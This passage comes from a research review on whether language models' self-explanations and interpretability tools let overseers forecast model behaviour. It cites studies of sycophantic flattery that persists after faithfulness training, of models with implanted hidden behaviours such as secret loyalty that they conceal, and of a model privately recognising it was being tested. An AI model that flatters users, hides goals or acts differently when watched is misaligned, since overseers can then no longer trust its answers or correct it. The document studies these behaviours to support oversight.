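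In both versions, the models chose the option that killed the men and spared the women. A preference for sparing women would account for this, but neither explanation mentioned one. Two answers from each model aren't enough to establish such a preference, since a model choosing at random would give the same pair a quarter of the time. In another evenly balanced dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. Running each version many times would distinguish a hidden preference from chance.

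Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas dataset, where the average normalized gain was 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes dataset. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made forecasts on dilemmas considerably worse, with a gain of −30%. An overseer who knew only that model's overall average of 34% would not expect this.

However, misleading explanations weren't mainly about sensitive characteristics. In the breast-cancer data, all five predictors failed 1.8 times as often when the altered case changed whether the patient had received radiotherapy. In the income data, changing race, sex or age made almost no difference to how often they all failed. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married manager, citing mainly her occupation, but a low income for an otherwise identical manager who was Black and divorced. Its explanation had mentioned neither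 race nor marital status. Because both changed, it is unclear from this pair which one affected the prediction.

All of these gains are for inputs close to the explained one. The tabular cases have between 8 and 13 features, and at least six stayed the same in every pair. When the researchers allowed up to three and then five features to differ, the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell at each step. Even the most distant cases were ordinary patients or employees from the same dataset. The results support using self-explanations to predict how a model will treat a slightly different applicant, but they don't show that explanations would help with kinds of input the model has never received.

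### Why people gained less than machines

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published by Hong and Roth in January 2026, also tested people. Predictors read a general-knowledge question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question. Three language models wrote some of the follow-ups. The researchers made the others by adding facts to the original question, replacing a key term, changing a word such as "all" to "some", or altering an assumption.

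Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker machine predictor, GPT-3.5, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. The 28 human participants, mostly frequent users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The human results don't support the paper's conclusion that explanations help both people and language models anticipate a model's behaviour. Even if each percentage is based on 700 independent forecasts, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +7 points. All participants also made forecasts without explanations first, so any improvement could come partly from seeing the questions a second time.

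Explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. With explanations, the average rating was between "confident" and "very confident", yet people were wrong on more than a third of the questions. The instructions encouraged them to quote the explanation when justifying a forecast, which may have added to their confidence. Feature attributions similarly made fraud analysts more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions.

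Part of the gap between people and machines comes from the scoring. Machine predictors could decline to answer, which counted as a wrong forecast, while people had to choose yes or no. The table shows how this affected forecasts of GPT-4's answers based on its step-by-step reasoning, for follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. Each cell gives the figure without explanations, then with them.

| Predictor | Questions answered | Correct, out of those answered | Correct, out of all questions |
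| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% → 91% | 84% → 88% | 48% → 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% → 92% | 86% → 88% | 66% → 81% |

The explanations mainly made the predictors willing to answer. If the predictors had guessed at random whenever they declined, the gain would shrink from 33 points to 16 for GPT-3.5, and from 15 to 7 for GPT-4.1. They might have guessed better than chance, which would shrink the gain further. People gained only one point on the follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap between people and the predictors. GPT-4.1 may also share many of GPT-4's beliefs about the world, which would help it work out what an explanation implies for a new question.

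Whatever the cause, the machines were poor substitutes for the participants. On the questions that people answered, the machine predictor's forecast matched theirs only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Each question had two possible answers, so chance alone would produce a match about half the time.

The machine predictors tended to predict too often that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer. Explanations generally reduced this tendency, most of all when the original answer was wrong. In Mayne and colleagues' study, predictors instead expected too many changes of answer, and explanations corrected that tendency too. An explanation can raise average accuracy by correcting a general assumption about how often answers change, even if it reveals little about how the model decides.

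### Criteria that apply to the new question

Participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* wrote a short justification for each forecast. These justifications suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question. For example, GPT-4 had explained that the National School Lunch Program provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. One participant inferred that lunch depends on eligibility, and used this to forecast GPT-4's answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch.

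Explanations added little when the follow-up was almost the same as the original question, because people already expected the same answer. They also didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. One participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 under the changed circumstances. Some explanations made predictions worse. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant switched from a correct prediction to expecting that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

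These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a stated criterion helped. To find out, researchers could label each explanation by whether it states a criterion that applies to the follow-up question, before anyone makes a forecast, and then compare the gains. A criterion plausibly helps because it connects the two questions, as an if-then rule does, while a persuasive detail about the original question may be irrelevant to the new one.

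A criterion is useful only if the model applies it consistently. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives a rough idea of how often models do this, since it scored only questions to which the explanation implied an answer. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's answers contradicted what readers inferred from its explanations 16% to 19% of the time. Some of these contradictions may come from differences in background knowledge, as with the weight of a dollar bill, rather than a failure to apply the criterion.

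### Reasoning, quoted sentences and single words

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer. The attribution method altered parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that most influenced each answer. GPT-5 mini then forecast each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of exactly correct forecasts across 1,204 pairs of questions.

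| Explanation of the original answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| That sentence and word, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
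| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

For Llama, step-by-step reasoning changed 332 forecasts from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, while single-word explanations changed 58 from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong. That single words didn't help is consistent with the earlier results for heat maps and highlighted text, where people could see which parts of the input a model used but not how it used them.

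Quoted sentences may have helped simply because they supplied text that the target model had read and the predictor, GPT-5 mini, hadn't. The prompts gave GPT-5 mini the questions, the original answer and the explanation, but not the passage. Rewording the evidence removed most of the benefit, as we would expect if this were the cause. For example, one quoted sentence states that Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in steam engines in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. The reworded version keeps only the patent, which was the subject of the original question, so it wouldn't help with a follow-up question about the invention.

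The choice of sentence mattered, since a random sentence from Llama's passages raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. The benefit also depended heavily on the predictor. Llama's quoted sentences raised accuracy by 16.9 points when GPT-5 mini was the predictor, but by only 3.9 points when DeepSeek-R1 was. Step-by-step reasoning still raised accuracy by 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1.

The reasoning may also have conveyed facts about the passage. In one case, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The predictor correctly forecast that the model would call the question unanswerable, but had little to infer about how the model makes decisions, because the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine.

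Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers, in order to separate information about the task from information about the model. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Because about three-quarters of the benefit transferred, they conclude that most of it came from information about the task. This agrees with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations. It also fits with predictors partly solving the task themselves, since reasoning about the passage makes the task easier to solve.

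The large advantage of reasoning over later justifications may be specific to Hong and Roth's experiment, where the reasoning was a summary of about 30 to 35 words. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose final explanations helped predictors more than their raw reasoning, which averaged 722 words. A model's full reasoning may therefore not be a better guide for an overseer than its explanation, even though the model wrote the reasoning first.

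### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A model can also explain an answer with a counterfactual, an input that would have changed the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such counterfactuals are true. They chose tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earn over $50,000. Seven models answered every input, which showed exactly where each model's answers changed. The researchers then asked the models for counterfactuals and gave each suggested input to the same model in a new conversation.

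When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually named an input that did change the answer, but it was often far beyond the decision boundary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its answers described the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is true but almost useless for predicting how o3 would value an ordinary house.

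When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models generally changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change 15% of the time when asked for it and 3% of the time otherwise. The failures weren't due to unstable answers, since for Llama 3.3 on the income task, 91% of the failed counterfactuals also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

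Both kinds of error would mislead someone predicting the decisions of the loan model from the start of this report, which approves an applicant with income 30 if their debt is 20 or less. "With no debt, the model would have approved" is true, but a reader who takes zero as the threshold will wrongly expect a refusal at a debt of 15. "With a debt of 27, the model would have approved" is false. An overseer who can run the model should test any counterfactual it generates, and can then try values between the original and the counterfactual to find the real threshold.

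These results are compatible with the more positive ones from 2026. A model's explanation may be right that age matters, and in which direction, but wrong about the age at which the answer changes. The 2026 tests grouped ages and other numbers into a few bands, so a predictor could often succeed using only the direction of the effect.

### Training models to explain themselves better

If explanations can be scored by the forecasts they support, developers can also train models to improve that score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters. One version of their method uses questions containing a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer:

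1. The target model answers the question with the cue, writing out its reasoning, and answers it again without the cue.
2. A second model reads the reasoning written with the cue and forecasts the answer without it.
3. If the forecast is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning, for example to admit that the cue influenced it. It tries up to ten times, until the second model forecasts correctly.
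4. Training makes reasoning that supports correct forecasts more likely and misleading reasoning less likely.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust its response to match the user's opinion. It still gave the flattering answer, so the training made its reasoning more informative about the flattery without reducing it.

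Because cues change only a minority of answers, plain accuracy would reward a predictor that ignored them. Hase and Potts therefore score forecasts by

√(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

where the detection rate is the share of cue-driven answers that the second model identifies, and a false alarm is an answer it wrongly blames on the cue. Training improved this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement extended to cues that the model hadn't encountered in training, and it was much larger than the improvement from instructing a model to explain itself faithfully.

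A second version of the method replaces cues with more varied follow-up questions, such as the same question about different things or with "most" changed to "least". In this version, training raised forecast accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, forecasts improved just as much for a predictor that never read the reasoning, so the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from better explanations. An overseer may still welcome a model that is easier to predict.

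Training with cues didn't improve results on varied questions, or vice versa. Training a model to admit the influence of cues in favour of an answer also helped little with cues against one, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. The score rose from 34% to 72% for favourable cues, but only from 53% to 57% for unfavourable ones. Developers may therefore need to train on each kind of influence they want a model to disclose, which they can do only for influences they have thought of.

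## Forecasting unfamiliar behaviour from a model's internals

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks hope to forecast behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Knowing how a model reaches its answers on familiar inputs may let them predict how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. Several groups have tested this since 2025 by scoring forecasts made by automated predictors rather than people. The predictors were language models, small classifiers and formulas applied to a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input.

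### Checking whether a familiar mechanism is still at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks for which earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism. In one task, the model might have to complete the sentence "Ann and Ben were working at a café, and Ann decided to give a book to" with the name that appears only once, Ben. According to the earlier research, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, stores that position, and then retrieves the name.

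The researchers use interventions to find where the model stores the position. They run it on a source sentence and a base sentence, then overwrite part of the base run's activations with the corresponding part of the source run's:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r is the list of activations at one place in the network, and Q is a matrix, learned through training, that picks out the part of r that stores the position. If the answer to the source sentence is the second name and the base sentence is about Carl and Dora, the altered run should answer "Dora", even when the correct answer to the base sentence is "Carl".

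Huang and colleagues use this knowledge to make predictions in two ways. In counterfactual simulation, they copy the stored position from an unfamiliar test input into runs on *k* familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, then compute

score = (altered runs that give the expected name) / k

The expected name is the one in the position that the model chose for the test input. A high score indicates that the model computed the position in its usual way, so its answer is probably right. If the score is low, the model probably reached its answer in some other way.

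Value probing takes less computation. The researchers train a classifier on familiar inputs to read the stored value, here "first" or "second", from the activations, then use its confidence as the forecast. A probability of 0.98 for "second" suggests the model will be right, while 0.55 suggests something has gone wrong.

They compared these methods with two that don't use mechanisms. One is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the words of its answer. The other is a correctness probe, a classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt.

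The unfamiliar inputs included changes that shouldn't affect the answer but lowered the model's accuracy, such as using the names of Chinese poets instead of common American names. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows one change for each task, with the best version of the confidence and simulation methods.

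| Task and change | Model's confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Which name appears once? Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? Worked examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, extra distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
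| Hide all knowledge of Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings. On familiar inputs it had no such lead, scoring between 0.79 and 0.999 on the five tasks, while the correctness probe scored between 0.80 and 0.96. Value probing did worse than the paper's abstract suggests. It scored only 0.60 on the city task even with familiar inputs, and it beat the best confidence score in just five of the ten unfamiliar settings.

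Counterfactual simulation differs from a correctness probe in several ways, so its success doesn't prove that causal features are the reason it works. Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on the tasks with prices, names and cities, applying the same kind of correctness probe at the end of the prompt and at the place where the model stores the causal variable. The probe at the causal variable scored higher in all six unfamiliar settings, by 0.11 on average. In the other two tasks, the two places were the same.

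The city task also included less familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues gave the model two worked examples before each question, both about cities in one country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, close to its usual 90%, and its confidence predicted its correctness as well as counterfactual simulation did (both scored 0.93). With examples from Suriname, its accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. This fits Hitchcock and Woodward's view that a rough generalization may do as well as a deeper account on ordinary cases but fail sooner on other cases.

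An overseer could use these methods to decide whether to rely on an answer, but they are less useful before a release. Both require running the model at least partway on the test input, and counterfactual simulation also uses the model's output. They predict whether the output is correct, so an overseer can infer the output itself only if there are two options and the overseer knows the right one. Someone must also have worked out the mechanism already. For the exam questions, the known mechanism covers only how the model picks an option from a list. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored slightly below the model's own confidence (0.785 versus 0.810).

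The changes were also mild. Each altered only the task's presentation or details, as if the loan applicants from the start of this report had filled in their forms in another currency. The known mechanism might not apply at all to a different kind of change, such as a shipping company asking for a loan.

### Models that agree until the data change

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to forecast which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs, using only its activations on familiar ones. This is closer to what an overseer needs to know before a release. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols of a string with *n* symbols. Two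 rules fit the training data perfectly:

- Equal count: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position *j*.

The training data contained strings such as "(())", which satisfies both rules, and "((()", which satisfies neither. The unfamiliar strings included ones like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but closes one before opening it. A model that follows the equal-count rule labels this string true, and one that follows the nested rule labels it false.

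All 270 of these tiny models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but that accuracy revealed little about how they would judge unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar strings, some followed the equal-count rule, some came close to the nested rule, and others fell between the two. Another 18 judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They couldn't have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets many of those wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from an early stage of training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

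To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, the components that determine how much the network draws on each earlier symbol. They looked for what they call hierarchical heads, whose attention separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They reasoned that a model with a head that did this on familiar strings had probably learned about nesting and would apply the nested rule to unfamiliar ones.

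This worked fairly well. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nested rule's answer on most unfamiliar strings. The method missed about a third of the models that did so. Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models they had held out, using the same AUROC measure as Huang and colleagues:

| Information used | Random held-out models | Models with unseen training settings |
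| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the network's depth, its width and the strength of weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's weights small. For the right-hand column, the researchers trained the predictor without any models that had a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The settings alone predicted best when the predictor had learned from other models with the same settings. They were almost useless for new combinations, where attention still helped.

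Li and colleagues found a similar result with 79 larger Transformers that turn English statements into questions. On familiar sentences, following the grammar and moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same question. On an unfamiliar sentence such as "The cat that doesn't purr does sleep", the first rule gives "Does the cat that doesn't purr sleep?" and the second gives "Doesn't the cat that purr does sleep?" Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary verb on the familiar sentences were more likely to follow the grammar on the unfamiliar ones, and the presence of such a head scored 0.76.

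### Patterns that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They used ablation, which means disabling part of a network and observing the effect. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols.

In the parentheses models, the effect of the ablation depended on the type of hierarchical head. Some heads consistently attended to the positions that break the nested rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less after the ablation, as we would expect if the heads helped to implement it. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nested rule, but they followed it more closely after the ablation, which means the heads' attention patterns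 had been making them follow it less.

A pattern can predict a behaviour it hinders if the two share a source. For example, a fever helps the body fight an infection but is still good evidence of one. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or useful components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, a forecaster can treat a sign-matching head as evidence that the model has learned about nesting.

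The reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by what they do on unfamiliar strings, which is information a forecaster doesn't have. When they classified heads by what they did on familiar strings, ablation tended to make models with either type follow the nested rule less. The classification matters because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to the violations on unfamiliar ones. The patterns a forecaster can see may therefore support the nested rule more than the reversal suggests.

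The English models are a simpler example of prediction without a demonstrated cause. The heads that attended to the main auxiliary, which had been identified on familiar sentences, predicted the models' behaviour, but ablating them changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. This doesn't prove that the heads normally do nothing, because other components may take over when they stop working.

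### Whether prediction needs causes

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared features within one model and found that those with a causal role predicted its behaviour better. Li and colleagues found, by comparing many models, that a pattern could predict their behaviour without causing it. Their method requires other models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known, and an overseer of a single large model rarely has a hundred others trained in nearly the same way.

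Huang and colleagues also found features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly. For instance, the model may need to detect that a name appears twice to answer correctly, but if it always detects the repetition, that feature can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. So a causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be a good predictor.

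Causes still matter when someone changes the model. If a developer evened out the attention of the sign-matching heads, someone relying on the correlation would wrongly expect the model to follow the nested rule less. In Woodward's terms, the correlation isn't invariant under that intervention. It could also fail under a different training method, and hierarchical heads were already weaker predictors for unseen training settings.

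Causal findings can fail on new inputs too. Evening out attention lowered the parentheses models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated. Someone who ran this ablation only on familiar strings could have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in a language model, in which a feature linked to refusals in chat did not generalize to ordinary web text. They argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They also give an invented example of why familiar data may not be enough. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors can't be distinguished from one that responds to men. Intervening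 on the neuron could show that it affects the output, but predicting how the model would translate a sentence about a female doctor would require knowing whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men.

### Predicting the effects of edits to real conversations

Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues chose tasks whose possible mechanisms they largely understood in advance. Most of what an overseer wants to predict isn't like that. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead started from odd behaviour in conversations with real users and tested whether tools for reading activations help to predict what would change it. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps:

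1. Run the target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have another language model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, run the target model again after each edit, and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate AI judge check how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

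In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with two parameters, max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max at 10 and min at 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returned 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

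Further edits supported the explanation that the names misled Gemma. The error rate was about 57% with "upper" and "lower", and about 20% with "range" and "offset". Removing the surrounding code made no real difference. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%. An overseer who knew this could predict that Gemma might misread other functions with misleading names, though the experiments tested only one function.

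Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into a forecasting test. Each item described a behaviour and an edit, and the predictor estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits with little effect were hard to rule out because the agent had selected them as promising.

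The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural language autoencoder turns activations into text. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, one language model writes a description of an activation and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together, which rewards descriptions that preserve information.
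- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

None of them helped. The AUROC scores for 1,294 forecasts about Gemma were:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
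| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Opus got about a quarter of its forecasts wrong without tools, so there was room for improvement. The tools still didn't help when the researchers varied the number of tool calls, tried a second target model, removed their filters for unclear cases, or had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight. This null result is stronger evidence than most in studies of explanations, because the test was large enough to detect small gains. With Opus as the predictor, every setting the researchers tried for the Gemma test changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004.

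### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use what the tools provided. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model that can't generate text to someone building a chatbot. The predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can generate text and those that can't, so the predictor lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the right direction.

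In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had supplied a well-known name itself and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer because "xqc" appeared only in that default.

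The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 edits that changed the behaviour. For just 3 of them (0.6%), at least one description that the predictor had requested stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Checking the descriptions for every word of the conversation raised this to only 1.2%. Less explicit clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already infer from the conversation.

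The missing link seems to have led the predictor to expect no effect too often. With the natural language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. An overseer relying on the predictor to catch small changes that could make a model misbehave would miss more of them with the autoencoder than without it.

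This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who intervened on the model both to find the relevant features and to make each forecast. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictor only to read activations, because changing the prompt would have been the same as running the experiment, and changing the activations would have come close. Their result is evidence against inferring causes from descriptions of activations. An account of the connections between a network's components might still help, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools may have failed because the connection isn't in the activations at all.

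The test also excludes rare failures, which are among the behaviours that matter most to an overseer, because the flagged behaviour had to occur in at least 30% of responses. The edits made small changes to ordinary prompts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the target model could try an edit instead of predicting its effect. They regard the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. If a tool fails this test, overseers have less reason to trust its answers to those questions.

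### Training a model to forecast itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. After a conversation, they asked the target model whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the yes-or-no answer measured in the experiment. They did this with Qwen3-8B, using experiments run by Claude Opus, and with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, using experiments it had run on itself.

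Both models became much better at forecasting the effects of edits to conversations held out from training. They also improved on conversations from a source the training data didn't include, an automated testing tool that puts models in difficult ethical situations. On both sets of conversations, they forecast about as well as Opus did from reading the conversation.

The training also carried over to prompts with planted cues, such as a user's opinion about who was in the wrong. This is encouraging because Hase and Potts had found that training on either cued prompts or more varied questions did not improve results on the other. The practical improvement differed between models, though. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with false alarms in 9% of the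 others. Qwen3.5-397B went from identifying none of these cases to identifying 11%, with no false alarms. An overseer could take Qwen3.5-397B's answer seriously when it is that the opinion mattered, but should infer little from the opposite answer, since the model still missed 89% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

The models don't seem to have had an advantage in forecasting their own behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Each model forecast the other's behaviour as well as the other forecast its own. Mayne and colleagues, however, had found that models' explanations of their own answers were slightly more useful than substitutes from other models. Another group had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but in a narrower test that used only planted cues. Karvonen and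 colleagues suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may take more data to appear when the behaviour is more varied. For now, an overseer could train a separate model to do the forecasting with little loss of accuracy.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers asked each target model why it had behaved as it did and trained it to give the explanation from CHIVE's investigation, including experiments that would support it. With and without the target model's explanation, five other language models then predicted the effects of edits. The untrained models' explanations didn't help, while the trained models' helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse.

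Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that confidently described specific edits and their effects but were often wrong. A strong predictor already forecasts well from the conversation, so relying on these explanations can reduce its accuracy more. The researchers suggest that Mayne and colleagues got better results because they tested decisions about structured data, such as patients' records, whereas CHIVE investigates mistakes and other unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. If so, self-explanations may be least useful for unusual behaviour, which is where people most need them.

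### Why the same tools help in audits

Tools that read activations have done better in audits, where an investigator looks for something wrong with a model without knowing what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with natural language autoencoders beat agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The autoencoders also helped Anthropic's researchers find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

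Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers train the models used in most audit experiments. They train a model narrowly to have a hidden quirk, which then appears in its activations as content that has no source in the prompt. In one experiment, researchers had trained a model to keep a word secret, and an investigator could find the word by reading the activations just before the model's reply and looking for concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. That strategy wouldn't work for the randomNum error, because its cause is in the prompt, along with hundreds of other words that could have been responsible.

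This explanation is plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't run the tools on implanted and natural behaviour in the same test. The tasks also differ, since an auditor looking for a secret word has to find it, whereas a predictor in CHIVE's test already knows the behaviour and the proposed cause and has to judge whether they are connected.

Even in audits, reading activations may not be the best approach. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models built with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that they don't disclose when asked. The most effective auditing tools used other language models to generate varied prompts for the target model. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. Models trained on documents written to implant it were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, so success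 with one kind of implanted behaviour is weak evidence about behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

Defenders of these tools often argue that they are better for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because its training data included prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the explanation found with the autoencoder was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. When a language model can list the likely causes this easily, an overseer mainly needs to find out which one is right, and can test that directly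 by editing the prompt.

### A turn towards monitoring

Developers have been moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the networks' mechanisms, but over the past year has shifted towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress.

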